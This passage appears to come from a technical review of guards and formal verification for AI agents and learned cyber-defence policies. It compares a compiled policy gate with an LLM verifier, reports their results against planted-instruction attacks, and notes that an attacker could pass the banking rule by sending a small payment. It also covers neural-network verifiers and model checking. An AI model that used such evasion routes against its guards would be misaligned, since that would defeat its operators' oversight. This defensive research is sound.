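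The checks in step 3 found many rules that could not work. From a retail clause about identifying the customer, the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past it. In the airline domain, the model applied a confirmation requirement to eight tools that only look things up or calculate, so the agent would have needed permission to check a flight's status. Structural defects like these affected 29 of 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of 53 proposed retail rules. After duplicates were removed, 10 airline and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate extraction with all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked.

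Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, in which simulated customers make requests to an airline or retail agent. They counted violations using separate, hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls executed | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
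| The same, if one "yes" covers a batch of changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Tasks passed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

In the third row, the undefended violation rate changes by about a factor of two depending on whether a customer's "yes" covers one change or several. The same ambiguity arises over whether an approval covers one isolation or several.

The airline results are weaker evidence than they look. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counts 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones the agent should refuse. An agent that never changed anything could therefore pass up to 48% of the tasks, and the gated agent passed 47.6%. With a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, the gated agent made only 28 changes in 250 runs, and its pass rate doubled from 22.8% to 46.8%. Yu and colleagues argue that the agent re-plans after a refusal and then succeeds. That may happen, but we would expect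 similar totals from an agent that had mostly stopped acting. The retail results are more convincing because the agent did nearly as much as before and broke far fewer rules.

They also tested the gate against planted instructions, using AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks. The attack success rate fell to zero, from 46.5% in the banking tasks and 70.5% in the workplace-messaging tasks. But in the workplace-messaging tasks, the share of ordinary tasks completed when no attack was under way also fell, from 90.5% to 14.3%. The main rule allowed only targets that the user had named, while much of the ordinary work involved channels and links that the agent had found by reading. A security agent would probably have the same trouble, since most of the addresses it needs to block come from logs.

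The zeros depend on assumptions about the attacker. NOMOS takes its facts from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims, so a planted sentence such as "the user has approved this" has no effect. But the banking rule treats anyone in the account's transaction history as trusted. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could become a known counterparty by sending the victim a small payment. AgentDojo's attacks cannot do this. Yu and colleagues wrote the AgentDojo rule sets themselves because the benchmark has none.

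### A compiled gate or a second model?

PolicyGuard leaves the rules in prose. Before each state-changing call, a second language model reads the whole conversation, the rules and a checklist, and either allows the call or blocks it and explains what is missing. The share of the airline tasks that agents completed in all four trials rose by 12 percentage points for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

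Kang and colleagues argue that a guard needs access to the history, and they prove a simple version of the claim. If the same call is correct after one history and incorrect after another, a guard that checks only the call must get one of the cases wrong. The command to isolate a controller is one such call, because it is identical with and without an approval. By their count, 29 of 43 airline requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. The argument is good against guards that inspect only a call's arguments, but weaker against NOMOS, which stores facts between calls much as the automaton stores its counter. NOMOS still cannot check a condition outside its vocabulary, such as whether the agent explained a charge properly.

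Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard and ran it on the same airline tasks. It passed 47.2% of tasks in a single trial and 38% in all five trials, while the gate passed 47.6% and 32%. Neither difference was statistically significant. PolicyGuard averaged 37.1 seconds per simulation, 74% longer than the gate's 21.3. Its verifier made 347 model calls over 250 simulations, one for each state-changing decision, while the gate made none and took about 3 microseconds per decision. Yu and colleagues also built the gate, and they have not released their code. Their comparison covers task success, running time and model calls, but not rule violations.

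Running time hardly matters for a plant controller. Even if the checks caused the entire increase, they took about 11 seconds per decision, and an operator who isolates controllers a few times a year can wait that long. The stronger argument for the compiled gate is that we can prove properties of it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a language model acting as the monitor has no exact specification of what it should allow after each history, so there is nothing to verify it against. The quality of such a monitor also depends on the model. Kang and colleagues lost half of the 12-point gain for GPT 5.4 when they used a smaller verifier, and when Yu and colleagues ran theirs on a local model, it passed only 16% of tasks in all five trials.

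*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, found that guards of either kind helped little against simulated customers who adapted their story each time the agent refused. The two defences, neither of which was NOMOS, were in the style of PolicyGuard and of ToolGuard, which compiles rules into code that checks a call's arguments. They reduced failures by only 8.35% to 9.41% on average. Failures included not completing the permitted part of a request, so a guard could not score well by blocking everything.

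### Is a proof of the wrong rule worth anything?

A proof can be valid even when the rule it concerns is not the one people intended. Kang and colleagues raise this objection to compiled rules in general, arguing that exact checking after the translation does not show that the translation was faithful. NOMOS itself provides two examples.

A telecom document required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a rule against sending a request while a bill was overdue, which is the only time agents should send one. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over old conversations, where this rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

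The other error was missed at first. The sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that also blocks cabin upgrades on those flights, even though the airline's rules allow them. The people who wrote the reference rules had made the same mistake, so the evaluation counted ten such upgrades as violations. Yu and colleagues discovered this only when they had another language model review the refusals.

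*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that a translation of written rules into formal ones is correct when both permit and forbid the same actions in every state the system can reach, a standard called mutual entailment. It concedes that nobody can check this directly, because prose is ambiguous, and that any automatic check will be probabilistic. It still defends explicit rules because people can trace each decision to a rule, tools can analyse the rules, and narrowing what the rules permit never undoes an earlier prohibition. Kang and colleagues prefer to give the verifier the original text at every decision, so that no single translation is treated as final.

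"Worthless" is too strong, because the telecom rule was wrong in a fixed, repeatable way, so a replay exposed the error with little effort. But the cabin error weakens the argument from readability, because people had written the same rule by hand without noticing the mistake. The argument from narrowing works only for safety properties. A tighter rule keeps all the old prohibitions, but it can also stop a defender from isolating a controller that an attacker is using to damage the plant.

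The objection is weakest against short rules about things that software can record exactly, such as the approval rule. Before anyone attempts a proof, a plant engineer could write down a few dozen cases with the right answer for each: an approval nine minutes old, one eleven minutes old, one for a neighboring controller, one from somebody who has gone off shift. Running the formula on those cases would expose most of the mistakes described here. The off-shift case would fail because the formula doesn't record who gave the approval.

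## How is a single decision of a neural-network policy verified?

The simplest property to prove about a learned policy is that it never picks a forbidden action for any observation in a stated set. An example policy reads only an alert score $x$ between 0 and 1 and either keeps monitoring a machine or isolates it. The machine is a plant controller, so its owner wants proof that the score alone can never trigger isolation. The input region $X$ is the interval from 0 to 1, and the unsafe set $Y$ contains every output in which the value for "isolate" is at least as high as the value for "monitor".

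Suppose the network $f$ has two hidden neurons. Each applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

The margin by which "monitor" outscores "isolate" is

$$m = h_1 - h_2 + 0.2$$

so the property holds if $m$ is above 0 for every $x$ in $X$.

It is easy to reverse the condition that defines $Y$ by mistake. In an example by Marzari and colleagues, a robot faces an obstacle, but their inequality for $Y$ describes turning away, which is the safe choice. A solver using it would report a violation for a robot that always avoided the obstacle.

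A positive margin rules out isolation only if the policy always takes the top-scoring action. Some defenders sample their actions at random, typically with probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. With two actions and a margin of $m$, the probability of isolation is $1/(1+e^m)$. A proof that $m$ is at least 0.2 therefore guarantees only that this probability is at most about 45%. Reducing it to one in a million would require a margin of about 13.8.

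### Searching for a counterexample

One way to check the property is to look for an $x$ that breaks it. A tester can try random inputs, or use projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that lowers the margin fastest and moves it back into $X$ whenever it leaves. Both methods take little compute, but they can miss a violation that exists. For example, a different network might have the margin $0.2 - 1000 \times \text{ReLU}(x - 0.999)$, which falls below 0 only when $x$ exceeds 0.9992. Testing 1,000 random inputs would miss this fault about 45% of the time. Gradient descent would usually miss it too, because the gradient is zero wherever $x$ is below 0.999.

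An exact search covers the whole region. Each ReLU is either on, so its output equals its input, or off, so its output is 0. Once a solver fixes the state of every neuron, the network reduces to a linear formula. In the two-neuron example, the input to $h_1$ is never negative, so its output always equals its input. If $h_2$ is off, $x$ is at most 0.5 and $m = x + 0.2$, which is at least 0.2. If $h_2$ is on, $m = x - (x - 0.5) + 0.2 = 0.7$. The margin is positive in both cases, so no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

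Satisfiability solvers automate this reasoning by treating the network and the negation of the property as one set of constraints. A solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds.

### Bounding every output at once

Bound propagation computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer, instead of looking for individual inputs. In the example, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.5. The lowest margin consistent with these ranges is $0 - 0.5 + 0.2 = -0.3$, and the highest $1 - 0 + 0.2 = 1.2$. The interval $[-0.3, 1.2]$ is an over-approximation, which means it contains every margin the network can produce and perhaps some it cannot.

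There are three possible outcomes:

- If the lower bound is above 0, the property is proved.
- If the upper bound is 0 or less, the property is refuted, because every input breaks it.
- If the interval includes 0 and positive numbers as well, the result is undecided.

The lower bound of −0.3 leaves the example undecided, even though the exact search has already shown that the property holds. This bound combines $h_1 = 0$, which requires $x = 0$, with $h_2 = 0.5$, which requires $x = 1$. Splitting $X$ at 0.5 removes most of this inconsistency. On the left half, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 0.5 and $h_2$ is 0, so $m$ is at least 0.2. On the right half, $h_1$ is at least 0.5 and $h_2$ is at most 0.5, so $m$ is at least $0.5 - 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.2$. Both halves are safe, which proves the property for all of $X$.

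Bounds are a poor way to disprove a property. One bad input is enough to make the property false, but bounds can disprove it only if every input in the region violates it. Most tools therefore search for counterexamples first and compute bounds if they find none.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unsafe policy as safe, and complete if it always determines whether a policy is safe, given enough time. Interval bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete.

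### Why the problem is hard

A network with $n$ ReLU neurons has up to $2^n$ on-off patterns. The winning CAGE 2 defender has 64 hidden units, so if they are ReLUs, a solver could have $2^{64}$ (about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$) patterns to check. But many neurons are stable, meaning they stay on or stay off throughout $X$, and the solver needs to split only the unstable ones.

Brute force is slow because there are so many patterns to check. The problem is also NP-hard, which means that any method that solved every case quickly could be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

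We can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true (1) and false (0) values satisfies every clause in a list. A clause such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$" fails only when $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$. The neuron $\text{ReLU}(b - a - c)$ outputs 1 in that case and 0 for all other choices of 0s and 1s. Since a network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, each variable needs two more neurons, combined as $\text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(2a - 1)$, which is 0 if $a$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input that makes all these terms 0 solves the puzzle, so a fast verifier for ReLU networks, even those with only one hidden layer, would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

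NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many individual cases are manageable. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, includes 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. In 2025, three tools solved all 100, while the other four solved between 10 and 59 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

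### Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

Interval bounds lose the information that $h_1$ and $h_2$ depend on the same $x$. Linear relaxation keeps it by placing each ReLU between two straight lines. The input to $h_2$ runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and over that range the ReLU curve never rises above the line joining its endpoints, which works out as $h_2 \le 0.5x$. Since $h_1 = x$ throughout $X$,

$$m \ge x - 0.5x + 0.2 = 0.5x + 0.2 \ge 0.2$$

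This proves the property without any splitting.

Larger networks usually need splitting as well, because the errors from approximating curves with lines add up from layer to layer. Branch-and-bound computes bounds for a region, discards the region if the bounds prove the property, and otherwise divides it and repeats. A solver can divide the range of an input or treat a neuron's "on" and "off" states as separate cases. Dividing inputs works well when there are few of them, but halving each of the CAGE 2 defender's 62 inputs once would give $2^{62}$ pieces. If the solver divides on neurons instead, it eventually fixes every unstable one, leaving no curves to approximate. An exact linear solver can then settle each remaining case, so the combination is complete for ReLU networks.

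The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines these methods. Its CROWN procedure carries the straight lines through the whole network, and α and β are quantities used to tighten the resulting bounds.

The α values are the slopes of the lower lines. Suppose the owner also wants proof that $m$ never exceeds 1. Any line $\alpha(x - 0.5)$ with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below $h_2$, so

$$m \le x - \alpha(x - 0.5) + 0.2$$

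With $\alpha = 0$, the upper bound over $X$ is 1.2, which neither proves nor disproves the property. With $\alpha = 1$, the bound is 0.7, which proves it. The tool tunes many such slopes together by gradient ascent.

The solver uses the β values to include a split's constraint in the bound. Suppose the solver had split on $h_2$ instead. In the "off" case, $m = x + 0.2$, which has a maximum of 1.2 over $X$. But $h_2$ is off only if $x \le 0.5$, so $0.5 - x$ is never negative in this case, and adding $\beta(0.5 - x)$ for any $\beta \ge 0$ still gives a valid upper bound. With $\beta = 1$, the bound drops to 0.7.

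The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN can process tens of thousands of sub-regions at once on a graphics processor, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". It also works on functions other than ReLU, such as sine, if straight lines can enclose them.

### From ACAS Xu to a yearly competition

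The standard test case is based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and contains 45 neural networks that issue turn advice. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. It takes five inputs describing the aircraft and produces five outputs, the lowest of which determines the advice. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks with Reluplex, a solver that extends the simplex method for linear constraints to handle ReLUs. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some checks never finished.

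In the ACAS Xu benchmark of VNN-COMP 2025, tools had 116 seconds per check, and three of them settled all 186 checks. They proved the stated property in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47, meaning inputs for which the network violates the property. The exercise is now routine enough that MathWorks has included a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, in its software manual since the company's first release of 2026.

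The competition gives 10 points for each correct answer, nothing for a timeout and −150 for a wrong answer. One error cancels 15 correct answers, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 93.75% likely to be right. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. The table shows how the seven tools ranked in 2025, based on their scores on the 16 main-track benchmarks. The power-flow benchmark was in a separate track.

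| Tool | Score | Wrong answers | ACAS Xu solved (of 186) | Power flow solved (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,600.0 | 0 | 186 | 63 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,360.1 | 17 | 186 | no result |
| PyRAT | 1,218.5 | 2 | 185 | 39 |
| CORA | 954.6 | 20 | 183 | no result |
| nnenum | 740.8 | 0 | 186 | no result |
| NNV | 697.3 | 19 | 110 | 17 |
| SobolBox | 529.0 | 437 | 161 | 57 |

Except in the power-flow column, counterexamples that miss by up to a millionth count in these figures, because processors round numbers differently. The official ranking was calculated without this tolerance. It placed NNV ahead of nnenum but was otherwise the same.

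The power-flow benchmark is closest to operational technology. Its networks predict how to run an electricity grid when demand changes, and a second part of each network calculates how far the prediction breaks physical limits, such as the capacity of a transmission line. The property to verify is that the worst violation stays within a tolerance for every demand near a known workable case. The benchmark's designers chose ranges and tolerances for which simple gradient descent found no counterexample. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in five cases that gradient descent had missed, and proved the property in 58 others. The benchmark is a simplification, because its changes in demand do not exactly follow physical laws.

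*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344.0 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,278.6 and PyRAT with 1,813.6. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 cases. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool meant for non-experts, uses gradient descent and linear relaxation without branching. It still solved 1,551 cases (46%), on a machine with no graphics processor.

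A new specification format also allows properties that compare two runs of the same network. A security team could use it to check whether raising the alert score ever makes the policy less likely to isolate a machine.

### Can the verifiers be trusted?

A verifier with a bug can produce a false proof, and the competition's organisers detect only some of these. They usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they mark a "verified" result as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. The error counts in the table are therefore minimums.

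The SoundnessBench benchmark tests whether verifiers produce false proofs. Its 2025 version had 50 cases with counterexamples designed to be hard to find with gradient descent. α,β-CROWN found all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 but wrongly verified 12 cases, and CORA found none and wrongly verified 18. The α,β-CROWN team designed this benchmark and three others in the main track, so its perfect score probably overstates the tool's ability somewhat, but the other two tools' false proofs are errors regardless of who designed the test.

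Trust is a more pressing question for Vibecheck, which Wehbe and Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It solved 3,108 cases in 2026 with no recorded error, while NeuralSAT, an older tool, had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Bak also co-wrote the competition report, but the organisers ran every tool on the same cases, so anyone can compare the results. Vibecheck's record comes from testing and does not prove that the verifier is correct.

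A better remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof in steps that a much smaller program can check. An operator would then need to trust only the checker, regardless of how the verifier was written. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal, so most users must still trust the verifier's result without a proof they can check. Until then, running two unrelated verifiers on the same property is an easy precaution.

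### How large a network can be verified?

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard verification is. The 2025 results for α,β-CROWN suggest that the size of $X$ and the kind of network can matter more.

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Region covered by each proof | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The whole bounded state space | 12 of 12 |
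| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Part of the state space | 186 of 186 |
| Power flow | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Demand near a workable case | 63 of 69 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to one image | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Tiny changes to one image | 129 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one and all pixels of an image | 18 of 18 |

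The tool handled a network of 138 million weights better than transformers with about 70,000 weights. This is partly because the transformer benchmark excludes cases that a basic method could prove. Transformers also contain attention layers, which multiply varying quantities together and are harder to enclose between straight lines.

The proofs in the image rows cover very small input regions. In another image benchmark, with networks of up to 7.4 million weights, some proofs cover camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre. Security rules usually require proofs over much larger regions. For example, the rule "never restore the operational server if it shows no sign of intrusion" fixes a few inputs and leaves the rest free, so the proof has to cover every possible state of the other hosts.

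Rice and colleagues knew of no reinforcement-learning defender in production, so this section uses the CAGE 2 winner as a substitute for a deployed policy. It has 6,372 weights, half as many as an ACAS Xu network, but 12 times as many inputs. Neither year's benchmarks include a cyber-defence policy. The closest benchmark is a set of malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million weights, on which α,β-CROWN solved all 150 cases. Checking the CAGE 2 winner looks feasible, especially for rules that fix many of its inputs, but these results do not establish that it is.

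Defenders also differ from image classifiers because many of their inputs are yes-or-no facts. If a solver lets such an input vary between 0 and 1, it may report an impossible counterexample, such as a host that is 0.4 infected. A proof over the whole range is still valid, because the range includes 0 and 1. An engineer can rule out such counterexamples by adding the constraint from the 3-SAT construction that restricts the input to exactly 0 or 1.

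The gap is far wider for language models. The model in Koutidis and colleagues' remediation agent has 14 billion parameters, about 100 times as many as VGG-16. There is also no obvious way to describe "all harmless log messages" as a range of numbers. The competition's language benchmark avoids both problems by verifying only a small classifier of about 4,000 weights, which takes as input 30 numbers that a separate language model has computed from a sentence. The property to be proved is that all points in a box around a sentence and its rewordings get the same label. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647. A proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, and some points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

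### Bounds that hold with a probability

When a full proof takes too long, a verifier can instead bound the share of $X$ on which the policy picks an unsafe action. Marzari and colleagues describe several such methods. PROVEN and randomised smoothing assume a particular kind of random input noise or apply mainly to classifiers. The newer PT-LiRPA combines linear relaxation with probabilistic reasoning and needs no specific noise model, so it can handle larger policies.

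A small unsafe share is not reassuring, because attackers choose their inputs. The network with a fault above 0.9992 is safe on 99.92% of $X$, but an attacker would trigger the fault by sending the highest alert score.

NNV includes a method of this kind, which uses sampled outputs to predict a range for new ones with a stated probability. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, where it probably used this method, NNV reported 190 of 200 cases as verified, while α,β-CROWN proved 100. Counterexamples from other tools contradicted 19 of the 190. Those 19 answers were wrong as claims about every input, but they may have been correct as claims about probability, since a counterexample can be a very rare point in its region.

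SobolBox also relies on sampling, and its author describes its "verified" results as high-confidence but unsound. It gave 33 wrong answers on the 100 logic puzzles, where the inputs that matter can be a few isolated points.

Probabilistic bounds are better suited to random faults. If lost log messages sometimes leave a policy with incomplete data, a bound on the probability of a wrong action may be all the operator needs, provided the assumed loss rate is realistic.

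## How is behaviour over many steps verified?

In a simple example, a defender protects one critical server. At each step, a healthy network has a 2% chance of becoming compromised. From the compromised state, the defender's policy restores the network with probability 0.9, and the attacker permanently takes the server with probability 0.1. Starting from a healthy network, the chance of losing the server within two steps is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2%. A tester running two-step episodes would see a loss about once in 500 runs.

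Over a longer period, the network can be compromised and restored many times, and each time the server is at risk again. Let $h_k$ be the probability of losing the server within $k$ steps from a healthy network, and $c_k$ the same probability from a compromised one. Both follow from the values for one step fewer:

$$h_k = 0.98\,h_{k-1} + 0.02\,c_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = 0.9\,h_{k-1} + 0.1$$

Starting from $h_0 = c_0 = 0$, this gives $h_2 = 0.002$ and $h_{100} \approx 0.177$. If a step lasts an hour, the defender has a 17.7% chance of losing the server in about four days. Over 1,000 steps the chance is 86%, and with no time limit the loss is certain. Small improvements at each step also add up. A policy that restored the network 99% of the time would have only a 1.9% chance of losing the server within 100 steps.

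Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the general problem in the same way. Someone chooses a set of failure states, a number of steps $k$ and a threshold $p_{\text{safe}}$. The proof must show that from every permitted starting state, the probability of reaching a failure state within $k$ steps is at most $p_{\text{safe}}$. The calculation is the same as above, but with more states. The probability of failure is 1 in a failure state and 0 in any other state when no steps remain. Otherwise, it is the average of the next states' failure probabilities, weighted by how likely each next state is.

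### Building the chain from a trained policy

For a trained policy, nobody knows the transition probabilities in advance, because they depend on what the network does in each state. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compute them from a Markov decision process that describes the environment. The method has four steps:

1. Start in the initial state and ask the network for the probability of each action.
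2. For every action with a probability above 0, add the states it can lead to. Repeat for each new state until no more appear.
3. Combine the policy's probabilities with the environment's. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a)$.
4. Give the result to a model checker, in this case a program called Storm, which computes the probability of the bad event.

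Step 3 produces an induced Markov chain, a model in which only chance decides what happens next. Suppose the network in the compromised state picks "restore" with probability 0.9 and "monitor" with probability 0.1. If restoring always works and monitoring always lets the attacker take the server, step 3 gives the chain above.

The method uses only the network's outputs, so it avoids the on-off patterns that make a single decision hard to verify. The number of layers and neurons affects how long each query takes but not the size of the chain.

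The correct chance of losing the server in the example is 17.7%, but two shortcuts give very different figures. One follows only the most likely action in each state, as an earlier tool called COOL-MC did. That action is always "restore" in the example, so the computed chance is 0. The other ignores the policy and computes the highest probability that any policy could produce. This gives $1 - 0.98^{99}$, or 86.5%, which is the chance of losing the server within 100 steps under a policy that always monitors.

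Gross and Spieker compared the three calculations on policies trained for simplified versions of simple games.

| Event | Most likely action only | Actual policy | Highest for any policy | States in the actual policy's chain | Time for the actual policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: the player crosses the road | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 496 | 11 s |
| Crazy Climber: a falling object hits the climber | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 40,960 | 1,313 s |
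| Avoidance: a collision within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 15,625 | 1,325 s |

In Crazy Climber, the first shortcut gives a collision probability of 0.0 when the true value is 1.0. The gap is somewhat exaggerated because this property has no time limit, and any small risk that keeps recurring eventually becomes a certainty, as in the server example. The 1.0 therefore does not show that the policy plays badly. But the 0.0 is still wrong, and an operator who relied on it would deploy a policy that can fail, believing it was safe.

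The method requires discrete states and actions, and a policy that chooses each action using only the current state. A network defender sees only an observation, but an engineer can include the latest observation in the state. If the policy has a memory, the state must include that too. A language-model agent's memory is the whole text so far, which grows with each step. No state recurs, so the chain gets longer for as long as the agent runs.

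### An attacker who adapts

The 2% chance of compromise models the attacker as a random event. If the attacker adapts, we need the worst-case probability, $P_{\max}$. Suppose the attacker can be quiet or loud at each step. Being loud raises the chance of breaking in from 2% to 5%. After the break-in, the policy detects loud intruders more easily, so a loud intruder has a 1% chance of taking the server and a quiet one has a 10% chance.

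An attacker who is always quiet takes the server within 100 steps with probability 17.7%, compared with 4.6% for one who is always loud. The worst attacker breaks in loudly and then goes quiet, which raises the probability to 37.8%. Testing the defender against each fixed style would miss this attack, but a model checker covers every way of switching between them.

### Too many states

Each part of the system added to the model multiplies the number of states, a problem known as state explosion. If each of CAGE 2's 13 hosts can be clean, scanned, partly compromised or fully compromised, the network has $4^{13}$, or about 67 million, combinations. Gross and Spieker's program took about 0.03 seconds per state on Crazy Climber. At that rate, building the chain for CAGE 2 would take 25 days, even if the model left out decoys and the attacker's knowledge of the network. With 50 hosts there would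 be about $10^{30}$ combinations, too many for any computer to list.

Building only the states that the policy can reach reduced the number of transitions by about 30% to 40% for the policies that Gross and Spieker tested, but it removed no states. A policy that samples its actions usually gives every action at least a small probability, so it can reach almost everything that the environment allows. Following only the most likely action cut the Crazy Climber model to 8,192 states, a fifth of the full number. That smaller model is the right one if the deployed software also always takes the most likely action, so an operator can make verification easier by switching off sampling.

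The other remedy is abstraction, treating many similar states as one. For CAGE 2, a model could track the condition of the operational server and count how many of the other 12 hosts are in each condition, without recording which ones. This reduces 67 million states to 1,820, but the model can no longer express a rule about any particular one of those 12 hosts. The states in a group may also behave differently, because a trained network can respond differently to the same intrusion on two different machines.

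Bacci and Parker handle these differences with intervals. For each group of states, their method computes the lowest and highest probability with which the policy takes each action, and the model checker then uses the worst value in each interval. This gives an upper bound on the true risk, so a policy that passes this check is safe in the model.

Suppose the probability of restoring the network in the server example varies between 0.85 and 0.95 within the group of compromised states. The computed risk of loss within 100 steps then ranges from 9.3% to 25.4%. If the owner accepts at most 20%, the analysis cannot establish whether the system meets that limit, even if the true risk is 17.7%. The remedy is to split the group into smaller ones with narrower intervals, which brings back some of the states that the abstraction had removed.

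Bacci and Parker found that simple groupings of states gave bounds too high to be useful, because trained policies often choose very different actions in neighbouring states. Their program therefore samples states within a group and uses the results to decide where to split it. They also assume that the policy sees the full state and that each action has one definite result. They say that adding other random events would be easy, but that would not be enough to cover a defender that sees only part of its network.

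### Continuous systems

Water levels, voltages and temperatures vary continuously, so a program cannot check every state individually. Reachability analysis instead starts from the set of all permitted starting states and computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step. It then repeats the computation from each new set. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe for the number of steps computed.

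The computed sets are over-approximations, and the excess can grow at every step. Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank near a target level, starting within 10 cm of it, and every minute corrects half of the remaining deviation:

$$d_{k+1} = d_k + u_k, \qquad u_k = -0.5\,d_k$$

The true deviation halves every minute. A crude analysis bounds the two terms separately, with $d$ between −10 and 10 and $u$ between −5 and 5, so it bounds their sum between −15 and 15. The computed range therefore grows by half every minute. After eight minutes the water is within 0.04 cm of its target, but the computed range reaches 256 cm. If the rim is 2 m above the target level, the analysis cannot rule out an overflow.

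The error comes from ignoring that $u$ depends on $d$, just as the error in interval bounds on a single decision comes from ignoring a dependence. Substituting the second equation into the first gives $d_{k+1} = 0.5\,d_k$, which removes the excess.

With a neural-network controller, linear relaxation still leaves some error at each step. If its two lines lie 1 cm above and below $-0.5d$, the computed deviation settles at 2 cm, which is harmless. The same error matters more in a system that amplifies deviations, because if deviations grew by 10% at each step, the errors alone would add up to about 16 cm after ten steps.

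*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) describes two ways to get tighter sets, both of which take more computation. A tool can compute several steps in one calculation, which avoids adding an error at each step, or it can divide the starting set into smaller pieces. According to Nath and colleagues, such proofs are practical only for controllers with a few hundred neurons, while the models they wanted to use for planning robot movements have millions.

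The system avoids this limit by verifying only a small controller. The large model proposes a path, and the controller, which has at most 100 neurons, steers the robot along it. The proof covers the controller on one fixed path, for a range of starting positions and disturbances. A new path needs a new proof, so the system builds a library of verified paths and chooses from it during operation. Security teams could similarly let a language model choose among playbooks that they have verified in advance.

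### What the tools could prove in 2026

Each year, the ARCH-COMP competition tests tools for closed-loop verification on systems with neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, including a car's cruise control, a quadrotor drone and a docking spacecraft. Some benchmarks have several controllers or starting conditions, so there were 23 checks in total. The organisers do not rank the tools, and not every tool attempted every check.

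| Tool | Proved safe or successful | Found a violation | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The immrax figures could be off by one, because the report's table lists a violation for a satellite-style attitude controller that the text describes as verified. CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops.

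The networks are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and 12 inputs, and the time spans are short. Every benchmark that a tool fully settled involves at most 50 controller decisions, half the length of a 100-step CAGE 2 episode. Balancing a pole on a cart involves 500 decisions, and no tool proved it for the full range of starting states. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high frequency of decisions worsens the over-approximation.

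No tool solved the spacecraft benchmark either. The craft must stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. In CORA's analysis, simulated flights looked stable, but the computed set of reachable states grew uncontrollably. The organisers attribute the failure to the speed limit, which is the only constraint in the competition given by a nonlinear formula.

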